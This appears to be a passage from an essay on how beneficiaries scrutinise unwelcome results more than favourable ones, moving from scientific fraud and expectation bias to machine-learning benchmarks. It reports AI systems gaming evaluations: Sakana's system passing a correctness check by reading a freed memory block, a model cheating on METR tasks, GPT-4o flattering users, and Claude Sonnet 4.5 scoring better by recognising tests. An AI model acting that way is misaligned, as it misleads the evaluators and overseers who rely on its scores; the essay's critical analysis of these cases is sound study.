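The paper contained an error that nobody corrected for more than six years. In one set of runs, labs could also inherit a tendency to replicate, and the paper reported that replication rose slowly from 1% of studies to about 8%. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes how an independent programmer rebuilt the model from its written description and got a different result. The original program had ignored each lab's own replication rate, so replicating had no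 effect on a lab's success. In the corrected version, nearly all studies are replications after about 730,000 time steps, but they are careless because journals in the model will publish any replication. Once effort has fallen far enough, new findings bring labs more reward and replication declines again. The false-positive rate still ends up at 67%, so the original conclusion stands.

The model shows what would happen if publication counts decided careers. Smaldino and McElreath accept that hiring committees also consider the quality of a scientist's work, and that in some fields this may be enough to keep standards high. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. For small effects, power averaged only 24% in the social and behavioural sciences, and it did not improve between 1960 and 2011 despite repeated appeals for larger studies. This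 fits a system that doesn't reward careful work. But the model predicts that methods get worse, and power stayed about the same. Something may be limiting the decline, or most of it may have happened before 1960.

### Looking for errors only in unwelcome results

Selection works on whole laboratories, but an honest researcher can also go wrong within a single experiment by checking some results harder than others. Suppose that the true value of some quantity is 102 and the textbooks say 100. The apparatus may have a fault that adds 2 to the reading and another that subtracts 2, and each is present half the time. A researcher who gets more than 100 looks for a reason why the reading might be too high, and always finds the first fault if it is there. A reading of 100 looks right, so the researcher publishes it. The four cases are equally likely:

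| Faults present | First reading | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 102 | 102 |
| Only the one that adds 2 | 104 | 102 |
| Both | 102 | 100 |
| Only the one that subtracts 2 | 100 | 100 |

The published values average 101, halfway between the truth and the textbook, although every correction the researcher made was right. A researcher who never looked for faults would get 102 on average, because the two faults cancel out. On average, then, checking only the unwelcome readings is worse here than not checking at all. (Physicists sometimes use blind analysis, which hides the result until the corrections are finished, for this reason.)

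One case in Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* is the first quantitative measurement of the pressure of light. The physicists Nichols and Hull reported that their result agreed with theory to within 1%. Others later found that the pair had used a wrong constant, taken some logarithms to the wrong base and made mistakes with units. Correcting these errors widened the gap to 10%. Jeng suggests that Nichols and Hull would have rechecked their calculations if the mistakes had spoiled the agreement, which is plausible but a guess.

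The American physicist Samuel Barnett is a more telling case because he changed his own answer. He measured a number that describes the electron's magnetism and got 2.0 and 2.3 in two sets of experiments. The correct value is about 2. He then heard that Einstein and de Haas, who expected 1, had found 1.02. When he repeated his experiments, he reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4.

### Measurements of the electron's charge

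The physicist Richard Feynman told the best-known story of this kind in his 1974 speech *Cargo Cult Science*. Robert Millikan measured the charge on the electron by watching charged oil drops move through air, but got an answer about 0.6% too low because he used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, each later measurement was a little higher than the one before, until they settled at the right value. He said that experimenters who got a number far above Millikan's looked for a mistake and found one, while those who got close to his "didn't look so hard".

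The published values support only part of Feynman's account. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists 17 values from 1913 to 1951. In units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, Millikan's 1917 value was 1.5920, and the modern value is 1.6022. The next new measurements in the list are Wadlund's 1.5924 in 1928, Bäcklin's 1.5988 in 1929 and Bearden's 1.6031 in 1931. These rise in order, as Feynman said. But Bäcklin's result jumped two-thirds of the way from Millikan's value to the modern one, with a margin of error that included the modern value, and Bearden's was too high. Only Wadlund's result looks tied to Millikan's, and one experiment can agree with a wrong value by accident.

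Millikan's value also lasted because few people could do better. APS Physics quotes the historian Gerald Holton as saying that other experiments didn't improve on it for a decade. NIST's *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts* explains the new method that led to the correction. Physicists measured how much charge it takes to deposit a mole of a metal such as silver from a solution, used X-rays on crystals to work out the number of atoms in a mole, and divided the charge by the number of atoms. Unlike Millikan's method, this one doesn't depend on the viscosity of air. When the two methods disagreed, physicists traced the error to a viscosity measurement by one of Millikan's students.

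The reviews that recommended which value to use provide better evidence of unequal scrutiny. In 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge rejected Bäcklin's result as suspiciously high, reasoning that the new method probably contained errors nobody had found yet. His caution was sensible, but he kept Millikan's value, which was calculated from the faulty viscosity figure. Millikan, who had more at stake, also kept his 1917 value in *The most probable 1930 values of the electron and related constants* (1930), adjusting it only slightly for new measurements of other constants. Birge had changed his mind by 1936.

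The story has grown in later versions. *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance* (2007), a paper on astronomical distances, says that "many subsequent experimenters" confirmed Millikan's value because nobody wanted to contradict a Nobel Prize winner. SciPython's list contains hardly any experiments that confirmed his value.

Jeng describes a less famous example, which is stronger evidence that physicists drift towards expected answers. American laboratories compared the national standard of electrical resistance with the theoretical unit, and the ratio should have been exactly 1 if all the calibrations were correct. Given the experimenters' own margins of error, there was only a 1 in 200 chance that the reported results would be so close to 1.

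### False positives from flexible analysis

In psychology and medicine, researchers more often look for an effect than a particular number, and they can choose how to analyse the data. By convention, a result is "significant" if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. If a researcher measures two unrelated outcomes and reports whichever is significant, the chance of a false positive is almost 10% (1 − 0.95²) when neither effect is real.

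Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect, and gave the imaginary researcher four kinds of freedom:

| What the researcher may do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Choose between two related outcomes, or average them | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people to each group of 20 if the first result isn't significant | 7.7% |
| Take account of participants' sex, or not | 11.7% |
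| Drop one of three experimental conditions, or not | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

A researcher can have a respectable reason for each of these decisions, but stops looking for reasons once the result is significant. If only a tenth of the hypotheses in a field are true, as in Smaldino and McElreath's model, a false-positive rate of 60.7% means that more than five out of six positive findings are false. The simulation shows how much damage these freedoms can do, but not how often real researchers use all four.

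### Jan Hendrik Schön at Bell Labs

Universities and employers share the credit for impressive results, so they also have something to lose by questioning them. Between 1998 and 2001, Jan Hendrik Schön, a young physicist at Bell Labs, an American industrial laboratory, published a remarkable series of papers on subjects such as a transistor made from a single organic molecule. According to Times Higher Education, some scientists thought he was certain to win a Nobel prize.

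Managers at Bell Labs heard about problems with Jan Hendrik Schön's work in the autumn of 2001. According to Physics Today's *Investigation finds that one Lucent physicist engaged in scientific misconduct*, they put the problems down to sloppiness and poor record-keeping. They may have believed this, but poor records were also a reason to doubt the results. The managers appointed a committee in late May 2002, after learning that figures in different papers looked alike. Other scientists were already challenging the papers by then, according to *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002).

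The committee considered 24 allegations about 25 papers and found misconduct in 16 cases. It cleared all 19 of Schön's co-authors, none of whom had discovered the fabrication, of misconduct. They would have found some of the work hard to watch, since the machine Schön used to apply a crucial insulating film was at his old university in Germany. CRN's *Bell Labs Fires Superconductivity Researcher* reports the committee's view that the co-authors had implicitly endorsed the results by putting their names to them. Physicists had no agreed standard for what a co-author should check, and the committee left open whether some of the co-authors had met their professional responsibilities.

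The journals didn't catch the problem before publication either. Physicists became suspicious when they noticed similar graphs in two Science papers and one Nature paper, according to Durrani (2002) in *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct*. Reviewers who see one paper at a time could easily miss such a similarity. Science retracted eight of Schön's papers in October 2002 and Nature retracted seven the following March, according to EBSCO's *Inquiry Reveals That Physicist Jan Hendrik Schön Faked His Research*.

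### Diederik Stapel

Bell Labs acted within a year of hearing the first doubts. The Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel invented data for much longer. *Flawed science* (2012), the official report by the Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees on his work at three universities, found fraud in 55 of his papers and in 10 dissertations he had supervised. Univers' *Levelt* (2012) says the fraud ran through his whole career.

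The committees also blamed Stapel's colleagues for not being critical enough, which they put down to carelessness and not involvement in the fraud, according to DutchNews' *Report into fraudulent researcher damns lack of critical culture* (2012). Medical Xpress' *Dutch psychologist apologizes for research fraud (Update)* (2012) quotes the committees' conclusion that "the critical function of science has failed on all levels". Three junior researchers finally reported Stapel in 2011, though they had more to fear from a powerful professor than his senior colleagues did.

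The committees also found that journal reviewers sometimes asked authors to leave out experimental conditions that had produced no effect. When honest researchers routinely leave out their failures, the literature fills with results that look too neat, and invented ones are harder to spot. So the careless habits that spread in Smaldino and McElreath's model can also protect people who cheat.

### How often critics are heard

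Scientists can also make a name by proving each other wrong. Feynman said that other experimenters will repeat an experiment and find out whether it was right, and that careless scientists don't keep a good reputation for long. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) defends physics on similar grounds, since physicists compare values of the same constant that different people measured in different ways. They found Millikan's error this way. A few scientists at Bell Labs helped to expose Schön, and Smaldino and McElreath co-wrote the paper that reported the mistake in their program.

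This works best when other people need the result and have an independent way to get it, which is not true of most findings. Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that less than 1% of psychological research is ever replicated. They add that, until shortly before they wrote, one leading psychology journal refused to publish failed replications of its own papers. The chance of exposure (q in the earlier inequality) is therefore small for an ordinary finding.

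*Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* (Hardwicke et al., 2022) examined 330 leading journals. Only 63% accepted critiques of papers they had published, and those that set a deadline typically allowed 12 weeks. Of 2,066 articles in the journals that accepted critiques, 1.9% had received one. The original authors replied to 44 of the 58 critiques, and in 41 of these replies they said their conclusions were unchanged. Many of the articles without critiques may have deserved none, and the figures don't include critiques that editors turned down.

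Two cases from 2025 show how much the speed of correction varies. In one, a paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) claimed that an artificial intelligence tool had greatly increased discoveries at a materials laboratory. Two of MIT's best-known economists had praised the paper, but they took their concerns to the university after an outside computer scientist questioned the work in January. In May, about four months later, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data.

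In July 2025, Science retracted a 2010 paper that had attracted worldwide publicity for describing a bacterium able to grow with arsenic in place of phosphorus. Science had published eight critical comments in 2011 and two studies that contradicted the claim in 2012, but did not retract the paper for another 13 years. Its editors did not allege fraud, and had formerly retracted papers mainly for misconduct. The authors still defend their data. Specialists could read the objections within months, but until 2025 the paper counted as much as a correct one in a tally of the authors' publications.

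## Machine-learning benchmarks: where score gains come from and who finds out

Machine-learning researchers can check each other's results faster than most scientists can. They usually report progress as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers, and anyone with the model and the software can run the test again. But this only shows that the score is repeatable, since a model that has memorised the answers will get the same high score every time.

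A benchmark score depends on the problems in the test set, the model that answers them, the surrounding software (often called a harness), and the scorer. The harness turns each problem into a prompt, limits the length of the model's output and the number of attempts, and picks out the final answer. The scorer marks that answer by comparing it with a key, running tests on it if it is a program, or asking another model to judge it. A change to any of these four can raise the score even if the model is no better at the work the benchmark is meant to represent.

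The best-known problem with test sets is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because developers train models on huge collections of web pages and people post benchmark questions on the web. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit in which OpenAI's GPT-4 worked out hidden answers from the popular MMLU exam 57% of the time, well above chance.

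They also object to how the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, chose its questions. The organisers kept only those that all five selected models had failed. Some of those failures were presumably bad luck. A new model of the same ability would be unlucky on different questions, so it would outscore all five.

The harness, which prompts the model and marks its answers, matters more than outsiders might expect. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes a prompt that improved one model's result on a maths benchmark by 19.4% compared with the default prompt, even though the added text was unrelated to maths. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the programs that mark answers. In one study, four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the correct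 one. In another, models acting as judges approved a response consisting only of a colon.

### Gains that authors do not trace

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained that researchers often failed to identify the source of their gains. Researchers might propose a new neural network design, change several other things at once, and credit the design with the whole improvement. Sometimes the real cause was more careful tuning of the training settings. Lipton and Steinhardt cited Melis and colleagues, who thoroughly tuned an older kind of language model and found that it beat newer designs that had supposedly overtaken it.

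Authors can look for the cause of a score gain with an ablation, removing one change at a time and testing again. Suppose a new design and better tuning together raise a score by 5 points, and an ablation shows that the tuning contributed 4. Other researchers would like to know that, but the author is left with a paper about a design that adds 1 point. Unless a conference requires the ablation, the author decides whether to run it.

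An author can also report a large gain by starting from a low score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on training language models to reason. Most of the papers reported a score for the starting model that was well below its official score or one measured independently, usually for mundane reasons such as an unsuitable prompt or a limit on answer length. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly tested.

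For example, a model might score 50% with a poor prompt and 65% with a good one. If training mostly teaches it to cope with the poor prompt and brings it to 68%, the paper reports a gain of 18 points, though a better prompt alone would have produced 15 of them. This is easy to overlook because scrutiny is asymmetric. A researcher whose new method scores badly will look for a mistake, but a bad score for the old model makes the new method look better, so nothing prompts the researcher to check it.

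### Training on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that a model's benchmark score can rise even when its training does not reward correctness. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers a problem several times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Its score before this training was 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1.

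The same trick mostly failed on models from other families, such as Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo, whose scores stayed flat or fell. Shao and colleagues also retested two published training methods that had done well on Qwen models and found that, with few exceptions, they brought no gain on the other families either. A researcher who had tried such a method only on Qwen could have reported a large and repeatable improvement without learning whether the new reward caused it.

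Part of the explanation may be the Qwen model's existing tendency to reason by writing computer code, which it could not run. About 65% of its answers used code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training on random or wrong rewards, the share with code rose to about 90% or more. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have lifted the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%. By this simple estimate, the increased use of code accounts for about 8 of the 21 points.

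Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits, and in a revision from February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping. This feature of the training algorithm limits how much each word's probability can grow in one update, as a proportion of its current value. With a limit of 20%, a word with a 50% chance can rise to 60%, while a word with a 1% chance can rise only to 1.2%. On their account, the algorithm therefore favours whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards carry no information.

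Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected contamination instead in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). They gave the Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for a Llama model of similar size. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, it completed none of the problems word for word.

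They then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only correct rewards produced steady gains, and random rewards made the training unstable. This is good evidence that leaked problems helped to produce the MATH-500 result, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes such gains to memorisation. Some of Shao and colleagues' results support this too. Random rewards added 10.2 points on a 2024 mathematics competition, but on the 2025 competition, which took place after the models' training data ended, every reward other than the correct one changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

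Contamination doesn't explain all the gains, though. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards also raised the scores of Llama and QwQ models. They calculated that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal, and proposed that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

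Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that proposal with two versions of an OLMo model, one from the end of its general training and one from slightly later, after its developers had begun feeding it more selected material. They trained both versions on exactly the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each combination, and tested them on synthetic problems:

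| Stored answers came from | Version trained | Starting score | Average gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same answers, so the number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward can't fully explain the gains. Neither can memory of leaked questions, since the problems were synthetic. Mao and colleagues think random training can bring out abilities a model has acquired but does not yet use reliably.

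The best scores in the table are much more impressive than the averages. In the second row, the best of 16 runs gained 66.5 points, while all 16 together gained about 72, so the other 15 gained less than half a point each on average. Mao and colleagues report both the best and the average, but a team that published only the best of 16 runs would appear to have found a remarkable training method.

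Contamination probably explains much of the original gain on MATH-500, but researchers still disagree about what else contributes. Several teams took more than a year to reach this point, even though the discoverers had openly called the result suspicious. An ordinary gain with a plausible explanation would not have attracted that much attention.

### Sakana AI's faster code

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes code for GPUs, the chips that train and run most large models. Sakana claimed that its programs often ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. Users of the social network X tested the published code and found serious problems within about a day. One reported that a program credited with a 150-fold speed-up was actually three times slower.

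The system had exploited its own evaluation. According to users who studied the code, the evaluation first computed the correct result with the standard program, then released the memory that held it. When the new program allocated memory for its own result, it received the same block, with the correct answer still in it. It could then pass the check without doing the computation, which made it very fast. Sakana acknowledged that the system had bypassed the correctness check in a number of cases, thanked the user who reported it, and said it would revise its paper.

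Nobody at Sakana needed to intend this gaming, because an automated search that keeps whatever scores highest will keep a cheat as readily as an improvement. The company's failure was to accept results that should have looked odd. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that Sakana had run the speed test twice and got wildly different results.

Sakana deserves some credit for the quick correction because it had published the code. Publication pushed q, the chance of exposure in the earlier inequality, close to 1. A company that announced the same speed-ups but kept the code private could have enjoyed the praise for much longer.

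### The Leaderboard Illusion

Commercial developers compete on public leaderboards as well as on scores they calculate themselves. On Chatbot Arena, one of the best-known leaderboards, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the operators convert the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues reported that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the result they liked. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its release of Llama 4.

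Choosing the best of many results raises a score even if all the versions are equally good. If measurement error typically moves a rating by 10 points either way (one standard deviation), the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions will on average appear about 20 points better than it is, an advantage that a company testing only one version doesn't get.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data from the Arena and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. These data help developers train models for the kinds of questions Arena users ask. In one experiment, training on more of the data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test that resembles the Arena. The experiment shows how much the data could help a developer, but it doesn't measure how much any company gained on the leaderboard.

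LMArena, the operator, replied that the paper contained factual errors, that any developer could test privately, and that it had publicly described its policy. It argued that a company is not treated unfairly when another chooses to submit more versions. It also rejected the assumption that the versions are equally good. A developer who tests 27 different versions and releases the one users like best may well be releasing a better product.

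That last point is sound, and votes collected after the release would gradually remove the effect of luck from the rating. But readers of the leaderboard could not see how many versions a company had tried, so they could not judge how much of a new rating might be luck. Both sides also had a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena depended on large developers to keep supplying models that people wanted to compare.

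Llama 4 also shows how a developer can gain by changing the model. Meta entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which ranked near the top of the Arena, but the version it released to the public ranked much lower. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

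OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems on which it advertised a strong result for its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI and Epoch AI, the organisation that built the benchmark, kept the funding private until the o3 announcement, so the public first judged the score without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test. The two organisations had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, though none of this shows that it did.

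### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from open-source software projects. A model must fix each bug, and the scorer runs tests to check whether the fix works. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024 and recommended it as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in February 2026, when the best models were solving about 81% of the problems.

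OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems (27.6%) that its models often failed to solve. It found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required details that were missing from the problem description, and others checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add. OpenAI also reported contamination. Leading models, including its own, could reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions, which suggests that the models had seen this material in training.

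The audit examined failures, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct work. It found about 82 faulty problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, so scores of 81% left very little room for improvement. A model that passes a test requiring unstated details may have memorized them, and contamination makes that a realistic possibility.

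The sample could not show how often the tests accept incorrect work, because problems with wrongly accepted solutions count as successes and mostly fall outside it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of this error, in which a program searched for repairs that were known to be wrong but would pass the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified problems sampled. Because the program was designed to find weaknesses in the tests, this figure measures how weak they are, not the share of ordinary successes that are false. Measuring that share would require an audit of passed problems.

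Problems that strong models keep failing are a natural place to look for errors, so OpenAI's choice makes practical sense. But it also means scrutinizing failures more than successes, and correcting only the faults in failed problems would raise every model's score. OpenAI's findings on contamination partly make up for this, because they cast doubt on successes, including those of its own models.

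In February OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. Later that year it audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation. Developers who had quoted their scores on either benchmark lost little, since customers and investors had already seen the figures. An audit done when scores are high can improve the next benchmark, but it comes too late for decisions people made while scores were rising.

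### METR's three answers

Checking whether a model cheated on a benchmark can greatly change its score. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

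The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, models would take about a year and a half to improve that much. An evaluator who ran the scorer without checking for cheating would have counted every cheated success and reported the highest figure, and the model's developer would have had no commercial reason to complain.

None of the three figures is clearly right. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher figures are not good estimates of what the model can do. The lowest may underestimate the model, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR published all three, so readers can see that the treatment of cheating determined the result. It was well placed to do this because its reputation depends on accurate measurements and it doesn't sell the model.

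### The GPT-4o update that users liked

A developer may also trust a good score and overrule people who have noticed something wrong. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the release, and in May it published a candid account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

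OpenAI wanted to make better use of user feedback, so it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so a model that learns from their approval can learn to agree with them.

Before the release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that specifically measured flattery, so the testers had only their impressions to set against several favourable numbers. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

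The A/B test could not have settled the testers' doubts. OpenAI had trained the update partly on what users approved of, and then tested whether users approved of it. A favourable result was likely whether the update gave people better help or merely told them what they wanted to hear. To find out why users liked the update, someone could have started by reading a sample of the conversations that users gave a thumbs-up.

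OpenAI said it would start treating behaviour problems such as flattery as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B tests looked good. It would also add evaluations for flattery, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and let some users try new versions earlier and give feedback. This account comes entirely from OpenAI, and outsiders can't check how seriously the testers' warnings were taken at the time. But the company had little reason to invent the detail that its own staff had raised doubts before the release.

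### When a safety score improves because the model recognises the test

Developers also publish safety scores, which they produce by placing a model in invented situations and counting how often it lies, sabotages its work or otherwise misbehaves. Such a score can improve because the model behaves better, or because it has become better at detecting when it is being tested.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it classifies as real and in 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 8.2%. If a newer version recognises four-fifths of them, the measured rate falls to 2.8%, though the model misbehaves with real users as often as before.

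Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The model did much better than its predecessors on Anthropic's tests of misbehaviour, but its responses often included remarks that it thought it was being tested. Such remarks appeared in roughly 13% of the conversations in one automated audit, according to the system card, the report Anthropic publishes with each model. Counting them probably understates how often a model suspects a test, because it can do so without mentioning it.

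Anthropic's researchers therefore looked for patterns of activity inside the model that seemed to represent the idea that a situation was artificial. They suppressed these patterns and reran the tests. The model misbehaved more in some of them, so part of the improved score depended on recognising the test. Anthropic reports that the model still generally compared well with earlier ones, which suggests that part of the improvement was real.

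The researchers properly investigated a favourable number, and what they found was partly unwelcome. The experiment is not conclusive, because they may have missed some of the relevant patterns, and suppressing activity inside a model can disrupt its behaviour in other ways. Only people with access to the model's inner workings can repeat the experiment, and Anthropic benefits if readers accept the conclusion.

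Anthropic also had stronger reasons to ask why the score had improved than most beneficiaries in the earlier sections had to question their own gains. The model's remarks appeared in plain English in the test records, where outside testers would see them too. Researchers already knew that models could recognise tests, so many of them would have discounted an unexplained improvement. In the inequality, both the chance of exposure and the value of a confirmed gain were therefore high. A company would have had less reason to investigate the same improvement in a model whose output did not mention any suspicion of being tested.

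### Who has a reason to build a better test?

Benchmark producers could in principle ask the questions that developers avoid. Several papers from 2026 examine whether producers have enough reason to do so, mostly with theoretical models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes a problem familiar from aid evaluations. The producer pays for a benchmark's validity but gets only a fraction of the benefit, so it spends less on validity than would be best for everyone.

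A producer that keeps only part of the benefit of validity can spend far less on it than would be best for society. As a simple example with invented figures, suppose that spending £x on validity creates a total benefit of £20√x. The best amount for society is £100, since beyond that point another pound of spending creates less than a pound of benefit. A producer that keeps a quarter of the benefit will stop at £6.25, a sixteenth of that amount.

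Esposito and Zhang also expect the cost of a useful benchmark to rise as AI systems improve, because easy questions stop distinguishing between them and only rare experts can write harder ones. They support this with pay data on over 1,000 professionals from micro1, a platform that supplies such experts. The data show that difficult evaluation work pays more, but the claim that producers spend too little on checking their benchmarks still rests on the theory alone.

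Benchmark producers can make some kinds of gaming harder by choosing how they combine scores. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) use the published scores of 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard to work out how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put its model in first place. The typical model needs to train on 13 tasks if the leaderboard ranks models by average score, and 22 if it ranks them by the share of rivals they beat on each task.

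That study uses real scores, but the cheating is hypothetical. The calculation assumes that a developer who trains a model on one task can make it do extremely well on that task without changing its results on any other. It compares how vulnerable different benchmarks are to this kind of cheating, but doesn't measure how many developers have tried it.

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, looked for signs of contamination in existing models. They had one copy of a model relay 100 multiple-choice questions to a second copy, which answered them. The first copy either relayed each question as faithfully as possible or deleted parts, reworded it and added irrelevant text. Damaged questions should be harder, yet several models sometimes did better on them than on the faithful versions. The researchers suggest that fragments of a familiar question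 had triggered the model's memory of it.

The gains may have less suspicious explanations. The faithful version passed through one copy of the model, while the damaged versions could pass through several, and the answering model saw all of them together. Several partial accounts of a question may draw attention to different features of it. With only 100 questions and several settings to compare, some models would also beat their baseline by luck. The experiment is a reason to examine those models further, but it doesn't establish that they had seen the questions.

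Evidence about the people who use benchmarks is thinner still. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, recruited mainly through the University of Waterloo. Most relied on colleagues' recommendations to choose a model, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards. Nearly all distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. Those working on language processing felt pressure to compare their work with the best published score, while those studying privacy, computer systems or how people use computers did not.

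Eight interviews can't show how common this is, but they may complicate the second of the four conditions listed at the start, that those who grant the reward already accept the rise as real. A reviewer who doubts a leaderboard may still expect authors to do well on it. Those authors gain little from confirming that their score is sound, because the reviewer's decision never depended on believing it.

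## How unasked questions distort the measure

Most scores contain small faults, such as a mistyped record, a wrong answer in the marking key, or a survey that went to last year's addresses. People who benefit from a higher score tend to look harder for the faults that lower it than for those that raise it. This can bias the score even if every correction is right, just as a researcher can bias a result by looking for faults only in readings above the textbook value.

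### Repairing only the faults that lower the score

Suppose a score contains ten faults that each lower it by one point and ten that each raise it by one point. The twenty faults cancel out. The beneficiary looks into low readings and repairs eight of the ten lowering faults. High readings cause no complaints, so the beneficiary comes across only two of the raising faults and repairs those as well. Two lowering faults and eight raising ones remain, and the score is now six points too high. In general,

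inflation = faults in each direction × points per fault × (share of lowering faults repaired − share of raising faults repaired)

which here is 10 × 1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6. A beneficiary who repaired 80% of both kinds, or none of either, would have an accurate score. More diligence makes matters worse if it goes only into bad readings: repairing all ten lowering faults and the same two raising ones leaves an inflation of eight points.

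An auditor who checked these repairs one by one would approve them all, but the list as a whole is more informative. If faults that raise the score were as common as faults that lower it, and the beneficiary had looked equally hard for both, there would be only about a 5% chance that at least eight of ten repairs would raise the score. Such a lopsided list is grounds for suspicion but not proof, because in some systems most faults do lower the score. For example, a program that crashes during a test usually scores zero.

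OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench, which concentrated on problems that models had failed, carried the same risk.

New faults keep appearing, so the inflation can grow. Suppose each year brings one new fault that raises the score by a point and one that lowers it by a point, and at the end of the year the beneficiary repairs 80% of the lowering faults and 20% of the raising ones. On average, the score will be 0.6 points too high after one year, 2.4 after five and 3.3 after ten, and will level off at 3.75. On a chart, this looks like a programme that made quick gains at first and slower ones later, as real programmes often do, even though the outcome it is meant to improve has not changed.

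Comparisons become less accurate when some beneficiaries are more selective than others about which errors they correct. A school that deserves 70 points but scores 76 because it leaves errors in its favor uncorrected will rank above one that deserves 74 and corrects errors whether they help or hurt it. If every school's score were inflated by the same amount, the ranking would be right, but too many schools would appear to meet a fixed standard.

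### What an unexamined rise is worth as evidence

People who rely on a metric can't see its faults. They see that it rose and, sometimes, a report that someone checked why. Suppose 60 of every 100 rises are real, and an inquiry catches 80% of the false ones and never rejects a real one. If every beneficiary inquired and disclosed the result, all 60 real rises would pass, along with 8 of the 40 false ones. A rise that passed would then have a 60 / (60 + 8), or 0.88, chance of being real.

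Now suppose that only half the beneficiaries inquire, and that they publish only clean results. If the ones with false gains are just as likely to inquire as the rest, the 100 rises divide like this:

| | Real | False |
|---|---|---|
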